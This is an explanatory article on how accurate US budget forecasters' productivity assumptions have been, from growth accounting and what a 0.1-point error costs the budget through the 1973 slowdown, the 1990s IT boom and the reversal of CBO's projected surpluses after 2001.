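# How accurate government productivity assumptions have been, and what that implies for AI planning

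## How a productivity assumption shapes a budget forecast

A budget forecast is an official estimate of what a government will collect, spend and borrow over the years ahead. The most widely used one in the United States comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan forecaster. CBO publishes a baseline, which projects the budget over ten years on the assumption that current law stays in force. The United Kingdom's official forecaster since 2010 has been the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which looks about five years ahead. The US administration also prepares its own forecast for the President's budget, and the White House (2026) compared the assumptions behind its 2027 budget with those of CBO, the Federal Reserve and a panel of private forecasters. Each of these forecasts depends on an assumption about how fast output per hour of work will grow.

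Small errors in assumed productivity growth compound over time. If the economy grows a tenth of a percentage point more slowly each year than forecast, the difference is barely noticeable after one year, but after ten the economy is about 1 percent smaller than forecast. Tax receipts fall further behind the forecast each year, and the government borrows the difference and pays interest on it. For the US federal government, this costs hundreds of billions of dollars over the decade, even if no tax rate or spending programme changes.

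### From hours and machines to potential output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It can rise because workers have more equipment, buildings and software per hour worked, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because better technology or organisation produces more from the same hours and capital, which they call growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

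The two add up in what economists call the growth-accounting identity:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital deepening)

The identity comes from a simple model of production, Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked, A is TFP and α is capital's share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Converting each term to a growth rate and subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the line above. If capital's share is 0.35, capital per hour grows by 2 percent a year and TFP grows by 1 percent, labour productivity grows by 1 + 0.35 × 2, or 1.7 percent. If total hours also grow by 0.1 percent, output grows by 1.8 percent.

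Statisticians measure output, hours and capital, then calculate total factor productivity (TFP) as the output growth that changes in hours and capital don't explain. TFP can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as immigration. CBO expected the surge in arrivals before 2025 to lower TFP for about five years, because the new workers were younger and had less schooling than the average worker, and to raise it slowly over ten years, because some of them were scientists and engineers.

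Forecasters use these pieces to estimate potential output, the output an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Betz (2025) explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast* that CBO estimates potential output with a Solow-type growth model, a standard framework in which output depends on labour, capital and TFP. The inputs are the potential labour force, the flow of services from the capital stock, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector. A separate statistical model of the whole economy projects actual output, which can run above or below potential for a while.

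CBO starts its TFP forecast from a weighted average of the past 25 years' growth, then adds the effects of anything that departs sharply from that history, such as a large change in research spending. Similarly, it estimates that an extra dollar of public infrastructure adds 12.4 cents to potential output on average, and it models the gain as higher productivity. Because the average covers 25 years, one unusual year has little effect on the forecast, but a lasting change in the trend takes years to show up unless somebody adjusts for it by hand.

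The OBR starts at a later point in the identity. It projects the adult population, the share of adults in the labour force, the sustainable rate of unemployment and average hours. It combines these to get total hours, then multiplies by trend output per hour. The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee use their judgement to set the growth rate of trend output per hour, which they lowered in 2025.

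Productivity figures are easy to compare wrongly, even when they come from the same office, because they can measure different things. CBO's "potential labor force productivity" is output per member of the labour force, which can drift away from output per hour if the working week shortens. Its headline TFP figure covers only nonfarm business, about three-quarters of the economy. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how faster TFP growth in that sector affects GDP. If it grows half a point faster each year, GDP growth rises directly by only about 0.38 points. But faster TFP growth also makes investment more attractive, and once the extra capital is in place GDP ends up about 5 percent higher after a decade. The full effect is therefore close to one for one, and the extra tenth of a point that CBO currently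 adds to annual TFP growth for AI comes to about 1 percent of GDP after ten years.

An error in the trend productivity assumption affects the later years of a budget forecast most. CBO relies on its short-run model for roughly the first five years and on its estimate of the economy's capacity for the last five, according to the *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that presses for lower deficits. The error has also had the most time to accumulate by then.

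### From output to tax receipts

Governments tax incomes and purchases, so forecasters must turn a GDP forecast into forecasts of wages, profits and spending before they can estimate revenue. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), wages and salaries average 42.1 percent of GDP over 2031 to 2036 and domestic corporate profits average 10.0 percent. Different taxes apply to each. Of the $8,301 billion in federal revenue that CBO projects for 2036, individual income taxes bring in $4,249 billion and payroll taxes $2,666 billion, together about five-sixths of the total. Corporate income taxes bring in $576 billion, customs duties $402 billion and everything else $408 billion.

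Two forecasters with the same productivity assumption can disagree about revenue. If more of the growth goes to profits and less to pay, the Treasury loses payroll tax on the difference and gains a smaller amount of corporate tax.

Progressive taxation works in the other direction, because income tax thresholds in the United States rise with prices or not at all, so when real pay grows, more of it is taxed at higher rates. The effect is small. Dynan and her co-authors cite a CBO estimate that an extra half a percentage point of annual TFP growth, sustained for thirty years, would raise revenue by 0.14 percent of GDP. A ten-year forecast can therefore treat revenue as a fixed share of GDP with little error.

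### What a tenth of a point costs

CBO projects revenue of $8,301 billion in 2036, or 17.8 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $46.6 trillion. It has real GDP growing by 1.8 percent a year in most of the period. If growth were 1.7 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 instead, GDP would be roughly 1 percent lower after ten years ((1.017 ÷ 1.018)^10 ≈ 0.99), a shortfall of some $470 billion. With revenue at the same share of GDP, receipts in 2036 would be about $83 billion lower. The revenue losses would start near zero and grow each year, totaling roughly $400 billion over the decade.

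CBO publishes its own estimates of this kind, which it calls rules of thumb. In the 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, productivity growth that is 0.1 points slower each year adds $71 billion to the deficit in 2034 and $304 billion to deficits over 2025 to 2034. Faster growth would cut deficits by about as much. The newest edition, from April 2026, puts the cost of its four scenarios at between $166 billion and $379 billion over 2027 to 2036, against total projected deficits of $24.4 trillion. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) gives an estimate within that range, with growth 0.1 points faster reducing ten-year deficits by about $220 billion.

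All of these are smaller than the $400 billion of lost revenue. Part of the gap with the 2024 figure arises because its window starts two years earlier, when every dollar amount was smaller. The rest of the gap comes from spending. Slower productivity growth means slower wage growth, and a new retiree's first Social Security payment depends on wages, so spending falls a little too. The government also pays interest on the extra borrowing, perhaps $40 billion over the decade in the example above, but slower growth tends to lower interest rates, which saves money on every bond the Treasury sells.

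The most important assumption here is how far interest rates fall when productivity growth slows. In CBO's 2024 rules of thumb, raising all interest rates by 0.1 percentage points, with nothing else changed, costs $324 billion over ten years. If a 0.1-point drop in productivity growth immediately lowered interest rates by the same amount, the saving would cancel the entire $304 billion cost of the slower growth. CBO must therefore assume a smaller or slower response. Yet in CBO's thirty-year scenarios, Dynan and her co-authors note, interest rates move by roughly as much as TFP growth does. The budget cost of a productivity error thus also depends on how bond markets respond, which is at least as hard to forecast as productivity.

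Spending raises a similar difficulty over longer periods. Dynan and colleagues estimate that half a point of additional TFP growth would leave US federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because benefits rise with prices rather than wages once people retire. The remaining 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to GDP, less the cost of higher interest rates. But Congress has kept most categories of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. If that continues, much of the gain disappears, which is why the three economists call the improvement "at least partly illusory".

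This probably explains why American officials and analysts disagreed so much in the autumn of 2026 about how much growth would stop the debt from rising. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 3 percent a year, and the Committee calculated 3.3 percent. Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, gave a rough figure of 5 to 6 percent at a Minneapolis Fed conference. Swagel's figure is easy to reconstruct. The debt ratio changes each year by roughly the primary deficit (the deficit before interest) plus the debt ratio times the gap between the interest rate and nominal growth. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of about 2.5 percent, nominal growth has to exceed the interest rate by about 2.5 points. Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, which implies nominal growth of around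 7 percent and real growth of around 5 percent. This calculation assumes the primary deficit stays at its present share of GDP. If spending instead stays near its projected dollar amounts while the economy grows faster than projected, the primary deficit closes by itself, and much less growth is needed to stop the debt ratio from rising.

### Judging whether a forecast was accurate

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn (what actually happened), so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Two common summaries of a run of errors are bias, which is the average error with the signs kept, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors with the signs dropped. The invented figures below show why a forecaster needs both. Two forecasters each predict productivity growth, in percent, for the same five years.

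| Year | Outturn | Forecaster A | Error of A | Forecaster B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| Bias | | | 0.0 | | +0.4 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 1.0 | | 0.4 |

Consistent overestimates of productivity growth can harm a budget more than larger errors that cancel out. Suppose forecaster A misses badly in four years out of five but has no bias, while forecaster B is closer on average but always predicts too much growth. By year five, productivity is about where A predicted, though receipts will have swung along the way. B's errors add up to a level about 2 percent too high, so a finance ministry that planned on B's numbers will have made commitments against revenue it won't receive.

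In a single year, recessions and rebounds swamp the trend, so a wide miss may have nothing to do with the productivity assumption. Over five or ten years those swings tend to average out, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the trend assumption. If assumed growth is 0.3 percentage points too high each year, forecast GDP will be about 0.3 percent too high after one year, 1.5 percent after five and 3 percent after ten. Three percent of the revenue CBO projects for 2036 is about $250 billion.

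Longer horizons also leave fewer independent tests of a forecaster's accuracy. A forecaster who publishes a five-year forecast every year for a decade makes ten forecasts, but consecutive ones share four of their five years, so eight positive errors in a row may all come from one surprise.

The outturn used to judge a forecast also changes over time. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first estimate as tax records and fuller surveys come in, and they periodically change their methods. They also revise hours worked, and productivity is the ratio of the two. Suppose an office forecast productivity growth of 1.8 percent, the first estimate was 1.4 percent, and a revision three years later raised it to 1.7 percent. The measured error would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 percentage points. Economists who want to know whether a forecaster used the available information well look at real-time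 data, the figures available when the forecast was made, and often score the forecast against an early estimate. Those who want to know how far the forecast was from what happened in the economy use the latest figures. The choice can change the verdict, so any comparison of track records needs to state which outturn it uses. The problem is worse for TFP and potential output, because their "actual" values are themselves model estimates.

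### Three ways to miss a budget forecast

A productivity error is only one reason why a deficit turns out different from the forecast. Budget offices usually divide the causes into changes in law, errors in the economic forecast, and technical errors, which cover everything else. Suppose a government expected revenue of 1,000 and collected 940. After the forecast, legislators passed a tax cut officially estimated to reduce revenue by 30. Analysts rerun the original revenue model with actual GDP, wages and profits and find that the weaker economy accounts for another 20. The remaining 10 is a technical error, perhaps because taxpayers claimed more deductions than expected or sold fewer shares at a profit. On the spending side, a typical technical error is misjudging how many eligible people will apply for a benefit.

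Changes in law are often the largest source of error in a deficit forecast, and the baseline deliberately leaves them out. Between January 2025 and February 2026, CBO raised its projection of deficits over 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion. This was a revision made before the actual deficits were known, but CBO explains revisions in much the same terms as errors. CBO (2026) attributed an increase of $4.7 trillion to the tax and spending law of July 2025 and $0.5 trillion to administrative actions on immigration, while higher tariffs reduced projected deficits by $3.0 trillion. By the 2024 rule of thumb, productivity growth would have to fall short of the forecast by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years to add as much to deficits as the July 2025 law alone. Any gap between the January 2025 deficit forecast and the eventual deficit would therefore be due mostly to that law, not to errors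 in the economic forecast.

The boundaries between the three categories are conventions. When a president raises tariffs by executive order, policy changes without legislation, and an office has to decide how to classify the effect. Laws also change the economy. In a working paper on the July 2025 law, CBO (2026) explained that its conventional cost estimate left out interest on the added debt and budgetary feedback, the changes in revenue and spending that follow when a law makes the economy larger or smaller. The $4.7 trillion includes both. If an analyst uses the conventional estimate for the effect of the law, the feedback is counted under economic errors, where it can look like a mistake about productivity.

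Data revisions blur the line between economic and technical errors in the same way. Tax receipts are cash, so the total hardly changes once the Treasury has counted them, but GDP estimates can be revised years later. If a revision shows that the economy was larger than first estimated, the revenue shortfall stays the same size, but less of it is attributed to the growth forecast and more to technical error.

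## From the 1973 slowdown to the IT boom: two turning points forecasters missed

US productivity growth slowed abruptly after 1973 and picked up after 1995. Official forecasters took years to recognise either change, so their forecasts were too high after 1973 and too low after 1995. CBO's *Labor Productivity* (2007) puts the trend in output per hour at 2.6 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.4 percent from 1974 to 1995 and 2.9 percent from 1996 to 2006.

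### The slowdown after 1973

Nearly all of the slowdown came from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that forecasters can explain least. CBO estimated in January 2001 that TFP in the nonfarm business sector grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1951 to 1973 and by 0.8 percent a year from 1974 to 1981. Growth in output per hour slowed from 2.7 to 1.4 percent a year, so TFP accounts for 1.2 of the 1.3 percentage points lost. Businesses kept investing, and capital per hour grew almost as fast as before.

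The slowdown was much less visible in total output, because the labour force was growing unusually fast as the baby-boom generation reached working age and more women took jobs. CBO estimates that growth in output per member of the labour force slowed from 2.2 to 0.7 percent a year, while growth in potential output slowed only from 3.9 to 3.2 percent, less than half as much. Annual forecasts were too noisy to help, since the President's economists typically missed the next year's real growth by about a percentage point, nearly as much as the productivity slowdown.

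Forecasters also had a plausible reason to expect a rebound. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, a deep recession followed, and productivity usually recovers after a recession. Anyone who kept forecasting the old 2.7 percent growth rate would have overestimated output per hour by about 7 percent after five years and 14 percent after ten. In a review of its forecasting record, CBO (2009) discusses changes in trend productivity growth, business cycles, and oil price shocks as sources of error. All three overlapped in the 1970s, so it is hard to say how much of any one forecast error came from productivity.

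CBO opened in 1975, too late to have forecast the 1973 slowdown, and CBO (2025) compares its forecasts with the administration's only from 1976 on. Long-range official projections were also partly statements of what a president's policies were supposed to achieve. The best evidence of when CBO adjusted is its early 1981 forecast that real output would grow 2.9 percent a year until 1986. CBO later estimated that potential output grew at that same rate from 1982 to 1995, so its growth assumption had come down to the new trend within about eight years of the slowdown. The match was partly luck, because the economy of 1981 had idle workers and could temporarily grow faster than its potential.

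### The "rosy scenario" of 1981

Ronald Reagan's administration published its economic programme in February 1981, and its forecast was soon nicknamed "rosy scenario". National Review (2004) defended the forecast by comparing it with two others for 1981 to 1986. The Reagan administration expected real growth to average 3.9 percent, the outgoing Carter administration 3.3 percent and CBO 2.9 percent. Growth averaged 3.3 percent, so Reagan's forecast was 0.6 points too high, CBO's was 0.4 points too low and Carter's matched the outcome. The magazine was therefore wrong to call Reagan's growth forecast the closest of the three, but right that it was not wildly out of line. The forecasts are also not fully comparable. CBO explains in a later review that its March 1981 forecast assumed current tax and spending policies would continue, while the administration's came from Reagan's revisions to Carter's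 last budget.

The budget error was far larger. Muris (2004) reports that the Reagan administration forecast a deficit of $45 billion for fiscal 1982, and the actual deficit was $128 billion. An overoptimistic growth trend can't explain a miss of $83 billion in the first full year. GDP was a little over $3 trillion, so overestimating growth by 0.6 points for one year would have cost the Treasury only about $4 billion in taxes.

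The recession that began in mid-1981 did much more damage, and CBO missed it too. In an update that year, CBO (1981) expected falling inflation and Reagan's tax cut to produce strong real growth in 1982, but output fell by about 2 percent. Inflation also fell faster than officials had expected, which reduced revenue because Congress had not yet linked income tax brackets to prices. Administration officials had also argued about inflation before releasing their forecast, and their last-minute changes left projected real growth at an average of 3.9 percent.

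### CBO's projections during the IT boom

By the mid-1990s, productivity had grown slowly for two decades, and forecasters had built that into their projections. In January 1995, CBO expected real GDP to grow by 2.3 percent a year from 1997 to 2000. It mentioned widespread anecdotes of productivity gains from corporate restructuring, which some analysts expected to raise growth across the economy, but it based its projection on historical trends. CBO published *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1996) in May instead of January, and reported that year that the economic outlook had hardly changed since December.

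The table below gives the longer-run projections from CBO's January outlooks, in percent a year. Productivity means output per hour in the nonfarm business sector. The last column subtracts the 2.9 percent trend that CBO measured in 2007 for 1996 to 2006.

| January outlook | Real GDP growth | Years covered by the productivity projection | Productivity growth | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
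| 1995 | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| 1997 | 2.1 | 1996–2007 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| 1998 | 2.2 | 1997–2008 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| 1999 | 2.3 | 1998–2009 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 1999–2010 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 2001 | 3.0 | 2001–2011 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

The actual growth rate of 2.9 percent is most comparable with the 1997 projection, because the two cover almost the same years. The later projections extend further into the productivity slowdown after 2005, so their errors over the full decade were smaller than the last column suggests. The 2001 projection may even have been too high.

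Other forecasters missed the speedup too. In January 1997, CBO projected GDP growth of 2.1 percent a year over the following decade, while the Clinton administration and the Blue Chip survey, an average of about 50 private forecasters, both projected 2.3 percent. Two years later, the administration's projection was unchanged and the Blue Chip figure had risen by a tenth of a point. CBO found in a 1999 evaluation that its errors resembled those of the other two.

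CBO's short-run forecasts of economic growth were too low every year from 1997 to 2000, and for the last three of those years it wrongly expected growth to slow. In January 1997 it forecast growth of 2.3 percent for that year, and the economy grew by 3.7 percent. Growth was 3.7 percent in 1998 against a forecast of 2.7 percent, 3.9 percent in 1999 against 2.3 percent, and 5.1 percent in 2000 against 3.3 percent.

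Much of the early rise in CBO's productivity assumption came from changes in how statisticians measured prices rather than from the boom. These changes accounted for about 0.4 points of the 1.8 percent that CBO assumed in January 1999. They lowered measured inflation and so raised measured real output, though they left output in dollars unchanged. Without them the assumption would have been 1.4 percent, only slightly above the 1.2 percent of two years earlier. CBO kept its underlying TFP trend at 0.6 percent a year, unchanged from its previous forecast.

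### Why forecasters saw the acceleration late

The data available at the time showed no acceleration. In January 1997, CBO measured growth in output per hour at 0.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1996. A year later its figure was 0.9 percent for 1990 to 1997, and in January 1999 it was 1.0 percent for 1990 to 1998. All three were below CBO's figure of 1.2 percent for the 1980s, although by January 1999 productivity had been accelerating for about three years.

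In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis published a major revision of the US national accounts. It began counting the software that businesses bought as investment, which is part of GDP. It had previously treated that software as an input used up in production, which does not count directly towards GDP. Together with better price measures, this raised real GDP growth by 0.37 percentage points a year for 1992 to 1998 and by 0.18 points for 1959 to 1992. The revision did not change hours worked, so the extra output raised productivity. In January 2000 CBO put average productivity growth since 1973 at 1.6 percent, up from the 1.1 percent trend it had reported a year earlier, and growth for 1996 to 1999 at 2.6 percent.

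The revision therefore changed the slow years as well as the fast ones. The new definitions accounted for about 0.3 points of the half-point rise in CBO's GDP projection between January 1999 and January 2000. Judging the 1997 projection against figures that include software overstates CBO's mistake, because part of the growth it appears to have missed was output that GDP did not yet include.

Forecasters had one warning in the data. Statisticians estimate the size of the economy in two ways, by adding up what it produces and by adding up what people and companies earn, and the totals should match. In fiscal 1993 measured production exceeded measured income by $63 billion. By 1996 income exceeded production by the same amount. If the income figures were right, the economy had been growing roughly half a percentage point a year faster than the GDP figures indicated. CBO described the discrepancy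 in January 1997 and warned that the figures might change substantially. A year later, when the gap was about $100 billion, CBO assumed it would shrink because income would grow more slowly than output.

CBO's method also gave heavy weight to the past. It estimated trends over long periods and allowed the TFP trend to change only after a business cycle peak, as it had done for the 1973 and 1981 peaks. This reduces the risk of mistaking a strong recovery for a lasting change, but the 1990s expansion lasted ten years and the trend changed in the middle of it. In January 1999 CBO even explained why its 1.8 percent projection was not too high, writing that productivity growth since 1973 had been so stable that the projection "may look optimistic".

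Falling inflation was another sign of the productivity surge. Unemployment in 1997 was 5.0 percent, well below the 5.8 percent that CBO thought compatible with stable inflation, yet inflation was falling. In January 1998 CBO attributed most of this to unusual conditions in imports, medical care and computers. Computer prices had been falling by about 20 percent a year since 1994, and CBO expected the decline to slow to about 15 percent once a worldwide glut of memory chips cleared. Prices fell by 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. The faster declines were partly a sign that manufacturers were getting better at making computers, which is productivity growth. CBO had noticed the falling prices but treated them as a temporary influence on inflation. In 2001 it concluded that the productivity surge appeared to have temporarily lowered the unemployment rate at which inflation stays stable.

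Economists had also learned to distrust claims about computers. Robert Solow, whose growth model underlies CBO's, remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had spent heavily on computers for years with no visible effect on national productivity growth. This was partly because computers were still a small share of the capital stock, so even very rapid growth in them added little to the total. That explanation implied that the effect would grow as the share did, but nothing in the record up to 1995 showed when that would happen.

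### Greenspan's reading of the same evidence

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed his mind earlier than most forecasters. CBO's January 1995 outlook quoted him as saying that any effect of improvements in the economy's capacity would be "evolutionary" and "gradual". By the autumn of 1996 he was arguing that productivity was already accelerating and that the official statistics were not capturing it.

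Greenspan's case rested on accounting. In a hypothetical example, if hourly pay rises by 3.5 percent and output per hour by 1 percent, labour cost per unit of output rises by about 2.5 percent. If prices rise by only 2 percent, profit margins should shrink. In the mid-1990s profits were growing strongly while prices rose slowly, so either the pay figures or the productivity figures had to be wrong. Greenspan suspected the productivity figures, especially for services, where, according to official data, output per hour had stagnated or fallen for years in industries that were buying large numbers of computers.

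His view affected policy. According to CBO, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate to 5.25 percent in January 1996 and kept it there for the rest of the year. During the first half of the year, bond investors had expected it to raise rates to head off inflation, but inflation stayed low.

Greenspan was right, but his success is weak evidence that judgement generally beats models. He was one official making one call, and CBO's economists also knew about the strong profits, the low inflation and the gap between measured income and output. The Federal Reserve could also correct a mistake more easily, by raising rates at a later meeting if inflation appeared. CBO had to commit to a growth rate for ten years, which Congress would use to decide how much it could afford.

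### Making computers and using them

By 2000 economists had enough data to study the sources of the faster growth. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel 2000) and *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh 2000) both used growth accounting, the method behind the identity in the previous section. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel worked at the Federal Reserve Board, Dale Jorgenson at Harvard, and Kevin Stiroh at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

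Computers can raise productivity in two places. When a chip factory produces more computing power with the same workers and machines, TFP rises in the industry that makes computers. When an insurance company buys those cheaper computers, its staff have more equipment per hour worked, which counts as capital deepening. The insurer's own TFP rises only if it gets more from the computers than their cost would imply, for instance by reorganising claims handling.

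The table splits the rise in productivity growth into these parts, in percentage points a year. The last column applies the same identity to CBO's January 2001 estimates. Parts may not add up to the total because of rounding.

| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 1991–95 | 1990–95 | 1982–95 |
| Later period | 1996–99 | 1995–98 | 1996–2000 |
| Rise in productivity growth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
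| Capital deepening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Skills of the workforce | −0.1 | −0.1 | not separate |
| TFP in making computers and other IT | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Other TFP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the CBO column, capital's contribution is its share in CBO's model, about 0.3, times the growth of capital per hour. From 1982 to 1995, capital grew by 3.1 percent a year and hours by 1.6 percent, so capital per hour grew by 1.5 percent and contributed about 0.45 points to labor productivity growth. From 1996 to 2000, capital grew by 5.0 percent a year and hours by 1.4 percent, so capital per hour grew by 3.6 percent and contributed about 1.1 points. TFP growth rose from 1.1 to 1.5 percent between the two periods.

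Oliner and Sichel found that almost all of the extra capital deepening was in computers, software and communications equipment. Including the gains in computer-making, they attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology. Their earlier work, using the same method, had found that IT contributed only modestly up to the early 1990s. The new result persuaded many colleagues. In a conference paper on IT and employment, Meade wrote that the new received wisdom was that Solow's paradox "is no more".

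The two studies agree closely, but they used similar methods and much the same government data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. They also attribute about 0.4 points to "other TFP", which growth accounting can measure but not explain. Optimists could read this as evidence that computers were changing how the rest of the economy worked. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued instead that much of the improvement outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods was the ordinary effect of a boom, when firms work their existing staff harder. Jorgenson and Stiroh argued for raising estimates of how fast the economy could grow, but said it was behaving rather differently from how "new economy" enthusiasts imagined.

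The split matters for a budget forecast because some gains last longer than others. Gains in computer-making last as long as chips keep improving quickly. Capital deepening fades unless investment keeps growing fast, as CBO pointed out in January 1999. A burst of investment raises the level of productivity, but growth falls back as the boom tapers off and more equipment wears out.

### How projected deficits became surpluses

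In January 1997 CBO expected federal deficits to continue indefinitely and to reach $278 billion by 2007. In 1998 the budget was in surplus for the first time since 1969. The table compares CBO's January 1997 baseline with what happened, in billions of dollars. Deficits are negative.

| Fiscal year | Projected balance | Actual balance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | −124 | −22 | 102 |
| 1998 | −120 | 70 | 190 |
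| 1999 | −147 | 124 | 271 |
| 2000 | −171 | 236 | 407 |

The productivity boom explains less of the improvement in the budget projections than the timing suggests. Between January 1997 and January 2001, CBO changed its projection for 2002 from a deficit of $188 billion to a surplus of $313 billion, an improvement of $501 billion. In January 1997, CBO assumed that potential GDP would grow 2.2 percent a year up to 2002, and estimated that growth half a point faster would cut the 2002 deficit by about $50 billion. It later estimated potential growth for 1996 to 2000 at 3.4 percent. The 1.2-point difference would therefore be worth about $120 billion in 2002, or about a quarter of the improvement. The new statistical definitions account for some of that quarter.

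The main surprise was how much tax the government collected from each dollar of GDP. In January 1997 CBO projected revenue of $1,634 billion for fiscal 1999, or 19.1 percent of GDP. Two years later it expected 20.7 percent of a slightly larger GDP, or about $1,814 billion. The larger GDP accounted for about $35 billion of the extra $180 billion, and the higher share of GDP for about $145 billion. Real growth had been far stronger than forecast, but taxes apply to incomes in dollars, and lower inflation than forecast left GDP in dollars only about 2 percent above the projection.

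The share rose for several reasons, and CBO could not fully separate them. Writing about 1997, it listed strong growth in taxable pay and profits, unusually large capital gains, and tax receipts that had risen relative to the incomes recorded in the national accounts. It also suspected that more income was going to households in the highest tax brackets. Wages and corporate profits, the most heavily taxed kinds of income, rose from 54.0 percent of GDP in 1994 to 57.2 percent in 2000. The October 1999 revision added $36 billion to recorded wages for 1998, which explained some of the previously unexplained rise but not the surge of 1995 to 1997.

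Lower spending also helped. In January 1997 CBO lowered its projection of 2002 Medicare and Medicaid spending by $31 billion because health costs had grown more slowly than it expected. The tax and spending laws of the early 1990s also reduced deficits, but CBO had already counted them in its 1997 baseline, so they explain why the deficit was falling before 1997 but not why it fell so much faster than projected.

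CBO then raised its projections after each surprise. In January 2000 it added more than $500 billion to projected revenue over 2000 to 2009 because of its stronger economic forecast, and another $366 billion to projected surpluses for technical reasons, including $141 billion from lower Medicare spending. The following month it told Congress to expect a surplus of $176 billion in fiscal 2000, and the actual surplus was $60 billion larger.

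### Raising the trend as the boom ended

CBO raised its assumption for trend productivity growth in two large steps. In January 2000 it raised the assumption to 2.3 percent and gave "considerable weight" to the possibility of a lasting break in the trend, though it said the data could not settle the question. In November the St. Louis Fed (2000) remarked that some readers might find CBO's latest ten-year projection disappointingly pessimistic because it assumed no further increase in productivity growth. In January 2001 CBO raised the assumption again, to 2.7 percent. Private forecasters made even larger revisions, and the Blue Chip projection of ten-year GDP growth rose from 2.7 to 3.3 percent in one year.

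The second increase came mainly from a change in how CBO measured capital. Investors have less time to recover the cost of a machine that wears out quickly, so each dollar spent on it must add more to output each year. Suppose investors want a 7 percent annual return on any asset. A power-station turbine that loses 5 percent of its value a year must add about 12 cents of output a year per dollar invested, while a computer that loses 35 percent must add about 42 cents. CBO had been giving computers too little weight compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics and some private forecasters. Correcting this, along with revised data, raised projected growth in potential GDP by 0.3 percentage points a year.

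The correction was well reasoned and brought CBO into line with other experts, but it made the forecast depend much more on continued heavy spending on computers. CBO projected that capital input would grow by 5.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2005, faster than the 5.0 percent during the boom. It also assumed that trend TFP would keep growing at its 1996 to 2000 rate for the whole decade.

In its January 2001 outlook, CBO described a "surprisingly rapid" slowdown in the previous months, with falling stock prices and less investment, but found no strong reason to expect a recession. It forecast growth of 2.4 percent for 2001 and surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the following ten years. A recession began that March, and business investment fell in both 2001 and 2002.

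## After the IT boom: revenues fell while productivity kept rising

In January 2001 CBO projected that the US government would run surpluses totalling $5.61 trillion over fiscal years 2002 to 2011, with the annual surplus growing from $313 billion to $889 billion. It expected the Treasury to have paid off all the debt it could buy back by 2006, and to hold about $3.2 trillion in spare cash by 2011. Instead, the government ran a deficit in all ten years.

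### What turned the surplus into deficits

CBO recorded its reasons each time it revised its projections, and later added up their effects. *Changes in CBO's Baseline Projections Since January 2001* (2011) shows a total deficit of $6,239 billion over the ten years, which is $11,849 billion worse than the original projection. CBO attributed $8,520 billion of the change (72 percent) to new laws and the other $3,329 billion (28 percent) to economic and technical factors combined. The 2011 deficit was still a projection at that point. The actual figure, which CBO used in its 2012 edition of the table, was about $100 billion smaller, so the proportions hardly changed.

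The table groups the years of the 2011 edition, in billions of dollars. Parts may not add up to totals because of rounding.

| Fiscal years | Projected surplus, January 2001 | New laws | Economic and technical | Resulting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | 1,069 | −1,034 | −983 | −949 |
| 2005–08 | 2,146 | −2,905 | −427 | −1,186 |
| 2009–11 | 2,395 | −4,581 | −1,920 | −4,106 |
| Total | 5,610 | −8,520 | −3,329 | −6,239 |

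In the first three years, forecasting errors worsened the budget almost as much as legislation did. Even without new laws, the budget would have been roughly balanced in 2002 and 2003, when CBO had expected surpluses of more than $300 billion a year. By 2007 the errors had shrunk to $11 billion, and revenue, excluding the effects of new laws, was within 1 percent of CBO's projection from six years earlier. Some of that was luck, since 2007 was the peak of a credit boom. The financial crisis then made the errors grow again, and more than half of the decade's economic and technical error came in the last three years.

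The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 cost about $1.6 trillion before interest. Annual appropriations, which pay for defence and most government departments, added $2.9 trillion, and interest on the extra borrowing added $1.4 trillion. For 2001 to 2006, Labonte (2006), in *The Federal Budget*, put the share due to legislation at about 60%.

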